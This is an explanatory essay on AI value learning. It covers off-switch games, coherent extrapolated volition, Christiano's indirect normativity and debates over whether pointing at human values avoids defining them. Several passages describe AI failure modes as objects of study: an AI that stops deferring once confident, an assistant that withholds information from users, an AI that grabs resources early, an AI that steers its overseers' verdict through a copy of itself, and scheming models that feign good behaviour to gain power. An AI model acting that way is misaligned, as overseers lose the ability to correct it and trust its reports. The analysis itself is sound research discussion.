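The off-switch argument relies on the machine's uncertainty about what people want, and a good learner becomes less uncertain. Once the machine has learned everything it can from people, it no longer gains anything by deferring to them. Critics call this the problem of fully updated deference. It appears in the example of Margaret's room if the AI's confidence rises and Margaret misjudges 5% of proposals.

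| AI's confidence that the move is good | Act at once | Wait, if Margaret never errs | Wait, if she errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8.5 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 |

In this example, the AI prefers waiting to acting only while its own chance of being wrong is greater than hers. At 99% confidence, it moves her without waiting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot that is certain of someone's preferences has a reason to defer only if that person is perfectly rational. They accept that a robot should not defer in some cases. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

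If the AI is right about Margaret, she loses little when it stops deferring to her. The danger is that a mistaken model of how she chooses can make it confident and wrong. The AI that misread the cup on her left could treat her complaints about the tea as slips. Armstrong and Mindermann add that an AI that correctly serves the wants of an irrational person gains by taking control from them or by making them more rational without their consent.

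Uncertainty protects Margaret only if the AI expects her response to reduce that uncertainty, which depends on its assumptions about how she chooses. Keeping the AI permanently uncertain would therefore not be enough. With even odds on tea and coffee, it was as uncertain as it could be and still had no reason to listen to her.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues offer a partial reply. Even a robot that knows exactly what someone wants may lack a fact that the person has, and so may choose something the person knows would be disastrous. The robot therefore has a reason to listen to the person even if it is certain what they value.

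### When each side knows something the other does not

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows when this reply succeeds. The AI can always defer without loss if the person knows everything relevant that it knows, but it never needs to defer if it knows everything relevant that the person knows. A highly capable AI with many sensors might come close to the second case, where the reply gives no protection.

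Between these extremes, the AI may defer only some of the time, even to a perfectly rational person. In one example, an AI has code for deleting a user's files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs the old or new operating system, and only the AI knows which one the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| User's system | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
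|---|---|---|
| Old | +3 | −5 |
| New | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits for permission, the user's best policy is to allow the code only on the new system, which is worth (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 on average. The best the pair can do is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75, which they get if the AI runs old-system code without asking and waits only when it has new-system code. The AI then avoids the off switch half the time, even though it shares the user's goals completely.

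Garber and colleagues show that giving the user more information, or the AI less, can make the AI defer less often rather than restore its deference. If either side can tell the other everything it has observed, the other can safely make the whole decision, but limited communication can also reduce deference. Their model assumes a single decision and no downside to taking up the user's attention.

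An assistant with the right goal may also have reasons to limit what a person sees. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) identify three in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*. One is to pass on what the assistant knows. If it can't send messages, it might hide the incompatible versions from a list of software so that the user picks one that works. Another is to learn what the user wants. The assistant might make two similar computers look very different, so that a user who simply picks the better-looking option reveals which kind they prefer.

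The third reason is human error. Suppose a user must choose between two settings. The better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability, and the worse one is worth 0. A full manual gives the exact values, while a summary only identifies the better setting, which then has an expected value of 4. If users make more mistakes when the difference looks small, as in a standard model of noisy choice, they get an average value of 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the manual, so the assistant withholds the manual.

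These incentives do not make the assistant hostile. A user who knows its policy can also learn from what it hides. For example, if the user knows that the assistant removes only incompatible software, they can tell that everything left on the list will work. If the user is rational and both sides can communicate freely, the first two incentives disappear. Emmons and colleagues still expect interference to matter in practice, because messages take time to read and people and machines sometimes misunderstand each other.

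## Pointing at an idealized process of reflection

An AI that correctly infers what Margaret wants also takes on her mistakes. She may want to stop taking her heart tablets because she misread a leaflet, or want her daughter's visits cancelled because of a quarrel she will soon regret. Some proposals therefore point the AI at what people would conclude if they reflected under better conditions than they will ever have, rather than at what they want now. Nobody will carry out this reflection, so the AI has to work out what they would conclude.

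Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an entry in an online alignment reference, gives Yudkowsky's argument for doing this. If the ancient Greeks had programmed a superintelligence with their ideals, they would have told it to promote personal virtues, including a glorious death in battle. Nothing they learned later would have changed its aim. People today may be in the same position. Someone who wants an AI to promote liberal democratic values would probably revise their definition after more discussion, but the AI would still be using the first version a million years later. Telling the AI to do "what is right" would not have helped the Greeks, because those words don't give a machine anything to compute. But they could have noticed that people sometimes change their minds for good reasons, and had the AI work out how their own minds would change.

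This is a strong argument against freezing any generation's ideals, but it doesn't show that reflection would have led the Greeks to better ones. Whether it would have depends on what was already in their minds to build on.

### Coherent extrapolated volition, clause by clause

Suppose Fred asks for box A, thinking it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in another box. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred really wanted the other box. Here we hardly notice that we are imagining a better-informed Fred. But suppose Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, and we want to know how he would program a superintelligence. He would need years of education and would have to answer moral questions that he can't yet ask. His answers would depend on how he developed along the way. Even so, some of his current wishes are relevant. He has never seen a paperclip, but he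 would not want anyone to turn the solar system into paperclips.

In CEV, the AI models people's minds and works out what they would wish if they met four conditions:

- *They knew more.* Fred would ask for box B if he knew where the diamond was.
- *They thought faster.* Someone plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. After another week's thought, they would prefer a method that needs only three ropes and a teddy bear. This clause also covers thinking more intelligently.
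- *They were more the people they wished they were.* Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. In fact he hates Steve, although he believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. With less hatred he would be horrified by his plan, so killing Steve is not part of his volition.
- *They had grown up further together.* People develop by talking to and influencing one another, so the AI should not predict what each person would become alone in a padded cell.

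The AI also tracks how far it can trust each prediction. "Spread" is unpredictability, as when someone has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, as when they would reject the banana if they got it and complain if they didn't. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the conclusion to the person as they are today. At a short distance they would readily agree, at a medium distance they would need a long education first, and at a long distance they would find the conclusion incomprehensible.

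The remaining clauses concern how the AI acts on the results. It acts where people's wishes agree, and it leaves their options open where the future depends on decisions they have not yet made. Agreement depends on how strong and clear people's wishes are, as well as how many people share them, so a strong, clear preference in 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one in 60%. The AI needs more agreement to bring about a particular future than to prevent one. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't grasp. Yudkowsky considers this a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. If humanity's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI must stop safely and visibly instead of guessing.

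Finally, the wishes are "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated, interpreted as we wish that interpreted". People may want the AI to disregard some of their desires, or to replace the whole procedure with another. CEV is therefore only a starting procedure for finding out what humanity would want to run, which might not be an AI. Yudkowsky had at first also treated it as a description of a good world to live in, but two days later he decided that this was a mistake. He also decided that his rules about agreement might not belong in the starting procedure, because people who have to compromise on every change would struggle to vote to end that requirement.

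### Doing what is right, or choosing among what is permissible

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes two alternatives to CEV. With the moral-rightness target, the AI does whatever is morally right, the idea being that a superintelligence might succeed in working out what that is (Haggstrom 2014). With the moral-permissibility target, the AI chooses the morally permissible action that humanity's CEV would prefer.

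"What is morally right" refers to the moral facts, if there are any. If those facts do not depend on what anyone values, the objective points to something other than human values and would rank outcomes the same way whatever people cared about. The permissibility target refers both to the moral facts, which determine which options are permissible, and to people's extrapolated wishes, which determine the choice among those options.

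Suppose the care-home AI has three plans, and the facts are as follows:

| Plan | Moral status | Place in people's extrapolated wishes |
|---|---|---|
| Sell the home and give the money to poorer hospitals abroad | Best | Third |
| Run the home well | Permissible | Second |
| Run the home in luxury by exploiting its staff | Wrong | First |

The AI would sell the home under moral rightness, exploit the staff under CEV and run the home well under moral permissibility. CEV doesn't rule out people putting exploitation first after reflection, though we might hope they never would.

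Bostrom considers the permissibility target because doing what is best could mean that people lose everything. If pleasure were the only good, for example, the best use of the matter in human bodies might be to build something that feels more pleasure. The permissibility target avoids this only if morality sometimes permits less than the best, which strict forms of consequentialism deny. Both targets also require moral facts that the AI can discover. Bostrom words the permissibility target so that the AI shuts down in a controlled way if there are none.

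Arbital describes a theory that would bring these targets closer together. According to this theory, when a person calls something "right", the word refers to the result of extrapolating that person's way of making decisions. A pill that made someone approve of murder would not make murder right, because their word "right" refers to the result of extrapolating the mind they had before they took it. Similarly, if there are six apples on a table, there are still six even if everyone miscounts them or a pill changes someone's count.

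An AI that followed this rule would gain nothing by drugging people, as long as it extrapolated from their minds as they were before it could influence them. Serving the wishes people had when the AI was switched on has the same advantage, but it could leave Margaret on a diet she no longer wants. Extrapolation handles this better because it includes the changes of mind she would make for good reasons, though it would still miss any change the AI failed to predict.

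### Christiano's definition

Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* gives the general form of such an objective, in which the utility of a world *w* is

U(*w*) = how good I would judge *w* to be after an idealized process of reflection.

A programmer would need a precise account of that process. Christiano (2012) tried to provide one in *A formalization of indirect normativity*. As far as he knew, his proposal was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions, though he did not think it solved the problem of controlling AI.

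The definition has five steps:

1. Researchers record a volunteer's brain activity. H is the model of a brain that a specified search finds when it looks for an explanation of the recordings.
2. T is an ideal computer with unlimited memory and speed.
3. In the imagined setting, the person modelled by H can run anything on T. They would probably begin by creating pleasant surroundings and a community to work with, made up of copies of themselves, simulations of other people, or people from simulated worlds like Earth.
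4. After as much thought as they want, they enter a number, U.
5. The real AI acts to make U as high as possible.

The AI can affect U, even though U may look like a fixed number, because the people in the simulation can use T to simulate our world too, find the AI there and watch what it does. If they would enter 0.9 for an AI that ran the care home well and 0.2 for one that neglected it, the AI can make U equal 0.9 by running the home well.

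Nobody ever runs this process, and the AI only has to reason about how it would end. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, an essay on Christiano's proposal, compares U to the number of primes below 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰, which is easy to define and hard to compute exactly. The comparison is somewhat encouraging, because mathematicians can estimate that number very accurately without counting. They use a theorem about how primes are distributed, which implies that about one in every 9 × 10²⁹ numbers in that range is prime. However, nobody has a comparable theorem about what people would conclude after a thousand years of thought.

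The computer T and the rules for using it are pure mathematics, but H, which represents the person, depends on recordings of a real brain and on a search for a model that explains them. That search is the pointer's reference rule. If it found a model that matched the recordings but reasoned differently from the volunteer in unfamiliar situations, the wrong model would set the AI's goal, and no step in the definition would reveal the error.

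Christiano also posted a short summary, *formalizing value extrapolation*, on the forum LessWrong, where one reader showed that an exact definition can be useless to an AI. Suppose the researchers replace the recordings with a cryptographic hash, a short code that is easy to compute from the data but practically impossible to reverse. The definition could begin with an exhaustive search for the data that produce this code, so H and U would be the same as before. But an AI that could not reverse the hash could not tell from the definition what U rewards. The reader also doubted that an AI could work out how a person thinks from the original recordings, even with computing power within a factor of about a hundred of what simulating a whole brain requires.

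Christiano answered that the AI could notice how well people predict one another, and then use their understanding or ask them. The reader replied that the AI would first need a usable model of people. This objection is weaker now that language models predict many human judgments, but an AI would still have to recognize that what it knows about people applies to H.

The AI might also do damage before it had worked out what U rewards. Almost any goal gives an AI a reason to gather resources, so it could start seizing them while it still knew nothing about human values. One reader thought that an AI clever enough to see that it should take over the world could probably also see that it should avoid destroying anything in the process. But it is much easier to work out that resources are useful than to work out what an imagined philosopher would think, so the AI might well learn the first before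 the second.

Readers also worried about the person in the simulation. Someone shut in a box for life to settle one moral question might become ill or resentful and answer out of spite. Christiano pointed out that a person with unlimited computing power could make the box very pleasant. But they might then create an attractive companion, then other pleasures, and never answer the question. Christiano added that the person would soon realize they were hypothetical, which might change their views on how much hypothetical people matter. They might even decide that self-interest is the right morality and direct the AI to serve the simulated people instead of the living ones. "You wouldn't want to run an AI with the values I lay out", he wrote, but a precise definition at least let people state such objections concretely.

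### Pointing at other civilizations' AIs

*Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (Bostrom, 2014) describes CEV as "far beyond our ability to code" and looks for simpler targets to fall back on. In one proposal, the AI imagines superintelligences elsewhere in the universe and does what they would tell it to do if it could ask them. Some might send a program that carries out the extrapolated volition of the civilization that made the AI. Others might send instructions that serve only the sender.

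Another version gives distant AIs a reason to help. The designers make their AI want other superintelligences to build some cheap object, such as a particular data file, which Bostrom calls a cookie. The AIs can't communicate, but each might predict what the others would do in return for a favour. If U₁ is the AI's main goal and U₂ is the fraction of distant AIs that build cookies, then, leaving out a tiny extra term, its utility when U₁ is positive is

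U = U₁ × (1 + γU₂),

where γ sets the importance of cookies. Suppose an attempt to program CEV fails and produces an AI that wants only paperclips, with 10¹¹ galaxies to turn into them. If γ is 0.1, getting 1% of distant AIs to build cookies raises its utility by 0.1%, so it would give up about 10⁸ galaxies in exchange. (Bostrom's figure is 10⁹, which is ten times what the formula gives.) Even if only a millionth of that went to AIs with some concern for humans, people would keep about 100 galaxies.

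The scheme needs much less information about human values than CEV does, because it relies on somebody else to supply them. It works only if there are distant AIs that care about beings like us and are willing to trade in this way. Bostrom presents it only as a second-best option.

### Different routes to different conclusions

"What Margaret would conclude after reflection" refers to one thing only if all reasonable ways of reflecting lead to the same conclusion. Suppose she believes that adults should be free to take risks, and also that nobody should stand by while a friend comes to harm. She then learns that a friend walks on an icy path every night. If she has spent the past month thinking about freedom, she may let him walk and make an exception to her second belief. If she has spent it with someone who broke a hip, she may try to stop him and make an exception to the first. Even once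 she has had both experiences, the earlier one may have shaped how she understood the later one. More facts about the danger would not settle the question, because her two beliefs conflict over what matters.

Some changes of mind also don't count as reflection. Arbital gives the example of a rotating pattern of pixels that alters a person's opinions by disrupting their brain. Any extrapolation procedure has to exclude such influences, but it is hard to say what the test for them should be based on. We can't tell from facts about the world whether a stirring sermon has given Margaret an insight or merely manipulated her. The test might be based on her present opinions, but she may have no settled view, and if her view were mistaken, she could never correct it. Basing it on her idealized opinions would be circular, because we would need the test to find out what they are. Brainwashing could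 also pass, because people who have been brainwashed may heartily approve of it.

Yudkowsky avoids this circularity by starting with Margaret as she is and asking how she would define wisdom if she knew more and thought faster. We can't ask how she would define it if she were wiser, because we don't yet know what "wiser" means. We then put the same question to the person who fits her definition, and repeat. The answers may eventually stop changing, though Yudkowsky accepts that different starting procedures may lead to different stable results. CEV could compare these results to see whether one is clearly best. If none is, he is content with any of them, provided it leads to a good world to live in.

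This is reasonable if all the results are good and differ only in detail. It is less reassuring if they differ on what makes a world good, since people would then need some other standard to tell which results were acceptable. But reflective people who never agree on the best world might still agree that some worlds are terrible. This supports Yudkowsky's rule that the AI should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about.

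The rule also helps with very distant conclusions. A version of Margaret who had absorbed every relevant fact might be so unlike her that she would have no more reason to trust that version than to trust a stranger. She could sensibly let that version warn her of a disaster without letting it plan her life.

### Whose wishes, and whether they agree

Individual wishes also have to fit together. Yudkowsky expects reflection to help, because many disagreements rest on factual mistakes, poor reasoning or impulses that people would rather not have. He adds that hatreds tend to cancel out. In his example, Israelis who hate Palestinians and Palestinians who hate Israelis want opposite things, while Gandhi and Martin Luther King loved everyone, so their wishes reinforce each other. However, forty residents who all wish one another well may still disagree about whether a good home is quiet or lively.

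CEV doesn't force people to agree, so it could turn out that humanity wants nothing in the relevant sense. In that case, Yudkowsky would let the designers try a few other definitions of "want", such as by extrapolating further or changing the order of the steps. They could look only for agreement, and only among a few definitions, because if they tried enough of them they could get whatever answer they liked. If the whole approach failed, he would allow them about three attempts at a different one. Choosing among three outcomes gives them log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, of influence over the future.

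People might also agree on something dreadful. Yudkowsky considers a world in which 80% of people remain selfish after reflection. They might allow anyone with a computer to create conscious minds and torture them, or vote to leave the other 20% out of the process. He refuses to write a list of rights into the starting procedure to prevent this, because then the programmers would be deciding for everyone, and he expects at least three of any ten rights he wrote down to be wrong. An AI given Bostrom's permissibility target would forbid the torture, if there are moral facts and the AI finds them.

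The designers must also decide whose minds to extrapolate. Yudkowsky would start with all living humans and let them decide whether to include chimpanzees. He would not start by extrapolating each person separately, because infants might then develop into something other than human adults. A baby's mind contains no wish to grow up as a person, and that wish comes mostly from parents. A shared procedure can later give individuals full control over their own lives, but he thinks separate procedures could never return to a shared one.

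The choice of the first group can affect the outcome even if that group decides whom to add. Suppose ten of the forty residents have dementia and the home settles questions by majority vote. The other thirty vote 16 to 14 to lock the garden at night. If the ten could vote and all opposed the lock, it would lose 24 to 16. But if the thirty first vote on whether to include the ten, the 16 who want the lock can keep them out. Yudkowsky concedes that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision".

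As a last safeguard, he considers appointing someone to look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no before the AI acts. This Last Judge could stop a catastrophe but might also veto moral progress. Many Americans in 1800 would have been appalled by the America of 2000, and even most abolitionists would have been shocked by interracial marriage. A judge shocked by the outcome would have to decide, using only their own unextrapolated judgment, whether the extrapolation had failed or people had become wiser.

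### When the AI can influence the verdict

The AI can only estimate what people would conclude. Yudkowsky thinks a rough estimate for humanity as a whole might be enough for urgent problems, even if individuals are unpredictable. For example, the AI might be 99% confident that 78% to 82% of people would accept some proposal. It would also have to avoid simulating people in such detail that the simulations became conscious, and he worries that this restriction could bias the results.

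Demski describes a problem that better estimates would not remove. An imagined society that reflects for centuries may well build AIs, and one of them could be a copy of the real AI that is meant to obey the society's verdict. Because the two run the same program, the real AI's choice of policy also determines what its copy will do. The real AI could therefore steer the verdict through its copy, without sending any message.

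Suppose the society asks the copy how to score care homes. A careful standard gives good care 0.8 and neglect 0.2, while a lenient one gives everything 1. If the society follows the copy's advice, the AI can score 1 by having the copy recommend the lenient standard, but at most 0.8 under the careful one. The AI then has no reason to look after anyone, like the agent that swaps its scoring program for one that always returns 1.

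Readers of *formalizing value extrapolation* raised the same worry about Christiano's scheme. One replied that the simulated people should take no input from the outside AI, and should be as wary of running a copy of it as of any other dangerous program. In Christiano's version, however, they have to examine the AI at some point, or its actions could not affect U. The reader therefore argued that the AI is supposed to influence the score but should not influence the people who decide how to score. Another reader thought the simulated people might relax this rule once they understood enough to do so safely.

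The remedy Demski discusses builds a similar distinction into the AI, which ignores any effect that its choices have on the verdict through its copies. It treats the society's standard as a fact to predict. If it thinks there is a 90% chance that the society will adopt the careful standard, then

good care = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.82

neglect = 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.28.

It provides good care, and it now gains nothing by having the copy recommend either the lenient standard or the careful one. The imagined society would therefore need some other reason to trust the copy's advice.

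## Does pointing avoid the need for a definition?

Designers who set up an idealized process of reflection have to specify who takes part, what they learn and which changes of mind count. This looks a lot like defining human values. Critics make the same objection to pointing an AI at learned concepts or at what people want. They say the designers still have to define what is good, only less visibly. Whether the critics are right depends on what they mean by "define".

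### Three things "definition" can mean

Suppose the care-home owners tell the AI to keep Margaret content, and someone asks them to define "content". The request could be for any of these:

- *Conditions.* A list of features that all content people have and nobody else has. Philosophers call these necessary and sufficient conditions.
- *A test.* A way to tell a right result from a wrong one, such as a sign by which the owners could recognize that Margaret is content.
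- *A reference rule.* Whatever determines which state of Margaret the word picks out.

Pointing to something does not require stating the conditions that define it. People recognized and traded gold for thousands of years before anyone knew what its atoms had in common. Nobody may ever be able to state the conditions for values. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) defines values broadly, as systematic preferences, and argues that most of them are implicit, so programmers cannot write them into a machine. This is a serious problem for a specification but not for a pointer, which can refer to something its designers cannot describe.

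A pointer can also have a target even if we have no test for recognizing it. "The heaviest rock on the far side of the Moon" refers to a particular rock, although nobody could recognize it. But owners who want to know whether their AI has found the right thing need at least a partial test. Fred can open the box and look for the diamond. Margaret's owners can notice some failures, such as her crying every night, but they can never confirm success.

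Every pointer needs a reference rule, and a value word does not supply one. *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?* (Klingefjord, 2024) points out that two people may have entirely different conceptions of freedom, and that the word does not tell anyone how or when it applies. Claude's constitution nevertheless included an instruction to choose the response that most encourages freedom, equality and brotherhood. In the care home, freedom could mean an unlocked garden gate, or enough help with walking for Margaret to reach the gate. A model that follows the instruction will act on some reading of it, and so will use some reference rule, but the word "freedom" does not determine which one.

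### The argument that the problem only moves

The critics' case has four steps:

1. A pointer has a target only given a reference rule.
2. Reasonable rules for "human values" pick out different targets.
3. Choosing among those rules settles part of what the AI will treat as good.
4. So the work of defining human values remains.

Spizzirri (2026) argues in *The Specification Trap* that assistance games do not close the is-ought gap. This is the problem, which goes back to the philosopher David Hume, that facts about what people do never imply, on their own, what ought to happen. An assistance game assumes that the person has a utility function and uses their behaviour to estimate it. Spizzirri writes that this "relocates the is-ought gap rather than crossing it", because the assumption that values take the form of a utility function is itself a claim about values, and did not come from the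 data.

Großmann raises a similar objection to a proposal that AI should follow principles produced by a fair process. He finds this more plausible than assuming a single correct set of values, but says it "moves the problem from finding the right values to defining a fair process".

### Rules that nobody wrote down

The first step is true, but it does not follow that anyone has to state the rule. Most people speak grammatically without being able to write a grammar. One commenter on the alignment forums gives the example of an engineer who programs a utility function into a robot. Someone could describe the robot's atoms as a circuit or as a program and ascribe different goals to it each time. But "the utility function I programmed" is unambiguous to the engineer, whose own picture of the robot supplies the right level of description. An AI that had learned how people talk about one another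 might understand "what Margaret wants" in the same way.

If pointing can replace a written definition, training data and a learning method can supply much of what the designers would otherwise have to specify. But the system's owners then have less control, because they cannot check a rule for mistakes if they cannot state it, and they may change it by accident the next time they retrain the system.

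### Where the rules agree

Armstrong's *Why we need a theory of human values* defends the second step because methods of finding out what people value roughly agree in everyday situations but can give different answers in extreme ones. Steiner makes a similar point about models of Margaret. Suppose the home could give Margaret a headset that puts her in a convincing copy of her old house, with her late husband in it.

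| Rule for "what Margaret values" | She has fallen at night | The home could offer the headset |
|---|---|---|
| What she chooses | Help her up | Offer it, because once she has it on she never takes it off |
| What she says | Help her up | Don't, because she calls it a fraud |
| What she would regret | Help her up | Offer it, because she would forget that it isn't real |
| What she would conclude after reflection | Help her up | Depends on how she reflects |

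Armstrong thinks it would be a mistake to ask whether regret or stated preference is the better guide to a case like this. The methods no longer correlate, so there is no reason to think that any of them still tracks something deeper. Designers would need another method to choose between them, and that method would require a theory of what human values are. The AI also cannot simply avoid unprecedented situations, because people want some of them, such as a world without absolute poverty.

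Familiar concepts can also become ambiguous when an AI gains new abilities. Spizzirri imagines developers who train an AI to value transparency, by which they mean explaining its reasoning clearly. The AI later becomes able to produce clear, convincing explanations that do not match its actual reasoning. "Transparency" could now mean clarity or faithfulness, and the original training does not determine which, because nobody needed to distinguish them at the time.

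At the other extreme, some outcomes are bad under every reasonable rule. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* notes that people can predict one another's attitude to a global catastrophe nobody has lived through, because it would destroy so much else they care about. The second step is therefore strong if the AI is supposed to find the best possible future, and much weaker if it only has to avoid terrible ones. Some futures would still be in dispute. For example, a world where everyone wears the headset might be a paradise under one rule and a catastrophe under another.

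### How much the choice of rule settles

The third step is true but incomplete. Choosing "what she says" over "what she chooses" settles whether Margaret gets the headset, but not whether she gets tea or coffee. Similarly, an electoral system doesn't determine the winner by itself, but it can decide a close race. If the four rules agreed on 970 of the next 1,000 decisions in the home, facts about the residents would settle those 970. The owners' choice of rule would settle the other 30, which might include the most important decisions.

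Großmann cites work on removing bias from language software, in which researchers removed the association between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the one between "queen" and "female". The researchers had to judge for themselves which association was a harmful stereotype and which was part of a word's meaning, because no statistical method could have distinguished the two.

Some choices may remain even after the designers have picked a rule. Spizzirri follows the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that some values have no common measure. Locking a garden gate, for example, makes the residents safer but less free. The AI could keep separate scores for safety and freedom instead of adding them up, but it would still have to lock the gate or leave it open. If Berlin was right, no amount of data about the residents would reveal the correct weights for safety and freedom, because there are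 none. The AI could ask the residents about the gate, but it could not ask them about every such decision.

### A rule compared with a list

Even if a pointer leaves work to do, it may leave much less than a specification would. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* rejects the claim that human values are irreducibly complex, because people value many things only as means to others. It uses the example of Miriam, who values being vaccinated because she expects it to protect her from flu. Suppose that avoiding flu is worth 100 points to her, and she thinks the vaccine lowers her risk from 10% to 4%. Then

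value of being vaccinated = (0.10 − 0.04) × 100 = 6 points.

If Miriam learns that a new strain has made the vaccine useless, the same rule gives vaccination 0 points. A list with the entry "vaccination: 6 points" would be wrong until somebody corrected it. But the rule replaces only the entries for means, so the AI still has to find out what Miriam values for its own sake.

A rule may also be easier to correct. Spizzirri argues that the danger comes from closing a specification, so that it stops changing in response to the process it governs. He accepts closed specifications for limited tools that people monitor from outside. A pointer can stay open because its target changes when the facts about people change. But one correction to a reference rule can change thousands of verdicts, so a mistaken correction does more damage than a mistaken entry in a list.

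Großmann distinguishes three problems that the critics' fourth step treats as one: deciding what the target should be, finding out what people want and what effects actions will have, and keeping up as the target changes. A pointer leaves most of the second problem to the AI and may help with the third. The designers must still decide what the target should be, though this is a smaller task than writing down human values.

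### Choosing one concept in a million

A more ambitious reply to the critics is based on description length, the number of bits needed to say which thing one means. If a model has a million concepts, its designers could number them and identify any one with about 20 bits (log₂ 1,000,000). Three letters of ordinary computer text take 24. Carlsmith makes a similar calculation in *Scheming AIs* (2023) for a model with 2⁵⁰ concepts, each of which would take at most 50 bits to identify. Nobody expects to fit a written description of human values on a single page, and even a page of 3,000 characters takes 24,000 bits.

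People disagree about how long a full description of human values would be. In the debate over Barnett's claim about language models, one participant said that if an older essay by Yudkowsky is right to trace human values to the human genome, those values must be far simpler than the genome, though the participant disagreed with the essay's theory on other grounds. The genome has about 3 billion letters, each worth 2 bits, so the upper limit would be about 6 billion bits. A commenter on *Value learning needs a low dimensional bottleneck* rejects this kind of reasoning because what a mind comes to value also depends on its experience, which contains far more information. The commenter adds that the length depends on computing power. With unlimited computation, a few bits might be enough, since simple physical laws ultimately produced both people and their experiences, but nobody could use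 such a description.

The address that points to human values is short because the model already has the concept, much as a page number is short because the reader already has the book. It is fair to count only the length of the address, since training has to produce the model's concepts anyway. Designers therefore don't have to write out human values in full. But they still have to find the right address and get the AI to act on it.

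### Making the concept move the system

Another participant in the debate used a story about cells to explain why it is hard to make the AI act on the concept. Alice wants to grow meat in vats, and estimates that she needs cells with about 500 particular gene variants. Bob tells her that researchers have published a program that scores any genome for this purpose, so her target is now very simple, because she just needs a genome that scores highly. Alice replies that she mentioned the 500 variants because cells will not acquire them by accident. She can use the program to find out what to put into the cells, but it gives her no way to put it there.

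Training is not likely to give an AI a particular goal just because that goal is easy to point to. If training chose among a million concepts at random, each would have a one-in-a-million chance of becoming the goal, however easy it was to point to. This argument applies equally to simple and complicated goals, so it does not depend on the complexity of human values.

Training does not select concepts at random, though. Carlsmith suggests that a model trained to be honest may first learn a slightly wrong concept of honesty, and that further training could plausibly correct it with a small change. But he warns that the model might instead acquire one of the many long-term goals that would lead it to behave well in training so that it could gain power later. He also doubts that a model must have a separate "goal slot" whose contents training could replace without changing anything else. If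 its motives are a tangle of habits and impulses, it may not be possible to insert a 20-bit address.

One reader objected that the story about cells fits only if nobody has any idea how to use a system's knowledge to direct its behaviour, and there are now several proposals for doing that. The story is still correct that having a perfect scoring program doesn't guarantee a way to use it.

### Ruling out the near neighbours

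Designers also need evidence that they have the right address. Suppose that 1,000 of the model's million concepts are close to contentment, such as politeness, looking cheerful on camera and not complaining. Narrowing a million concepts down to those 1,000 takes about 10 bits, and ordinary examples will do it quickly. The other 10 bits are harder to get. If each of the 999 wrong concepts differs from contentment in one case out of 1,000, a correct verdict on a randomly chosen case has a 0.1% chance of ruling out any particular one of them. To have a 95% chance of ruling out all 999, the owners would need about 9,900 correct verdicts, because

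999 × 0.999⁹⁹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

Well-chosen cases would be far more efficient. A question that half the remaining candidates get wrong halves the list, so ten such questions could be enough. But the owners would have to know where the concepts differ and be able to recognize contentment in strange cases, which means they would need a good test. The impossibility theorem for feedback also implies that no number of verdicts will rule out a candidate that always matches what the evaluator believes.

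How much evidence an AI needs also depends on how values vary. *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* suggests that human values may vary along only a few dimensions. This would cut the number of observed sequences of behaviour needed by a factor of about 200, compared with an estimate that assumes about 1,000 dimensions. The essay proposes testing this by asking people to compare pairs of options and seeing whether further comparisons soon stop improving predictions. Even with the reduction, according to the essay, an AI would need many observations and could still misunderstand the structure it had found.

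Some small errors in an AI's values may be harmless. Yudkowsky has suggested that small changes to an exact description of worthwhile happiness would make the resulting future much less valuable. His examples include a future in which people no longer get bored, and so replay one perfect experience forever, and a future without consciousness. Katja Grace, who studies the risks of advanced AI, replies that these are rather specific ways of being slightly different. An AI that cared a little too much about card games might run an excellent care home. But to know which errors are harmless, the owners would again have to recognize bad outcomes.

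### What people say and what they would endorse

Choosing what to point at is hardest when the same name fits two things well. One reader of Barnett's 2023 post thought that the two sides were talking past each other because they used "human values" in two ways. Barnett and most of the commenters meant what people say when asked what they value or what they would do in various situations. Yudkowsky and his colleagues meant what people would endorse after idealized reflection. According to this reader, GPT-4 or a random person could supply the first kind of values, but working out the second would take new concepts and moral arguments, and would be about as hard as making original scientific discoveries. The reader was also unsure whether the second meaning was coherent.

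Both meanings can have short addresses, because a model trained on human writing has probably learned the idea of what people would conclude after long reflection. But a 20-bit address only identifies that process of reflection, and someone would still have to work out what it concludes.

The two meanings also differ in whether anyone can check the result. The owners can check an AI's account of what the residents say they value by asking them. But if the AI predicts what the residents would endorse after a thousand years of thought, the owners can only compare that prediction with the residents' present opinions, which the reflection was supposed to improve on. The reflective meaning also has no single target until someone chooses a method of idealization, because different methods can lead to different conclusions.

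Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that labelled examples could not convey what "good" means, because people have not yet imagined most of the borderline cases and would have to argue them out. Barnett accepted that an AI meant to act on humanity's behalf without further supervision might need the meaning people would reach through that reflection. But he pointed out that Yudkowsky recommended building AIs for limited tasks first. An AI that has to cure cancer needs to know that it must not kill the patients, but it doesn't need a complete account of what is good to know that.

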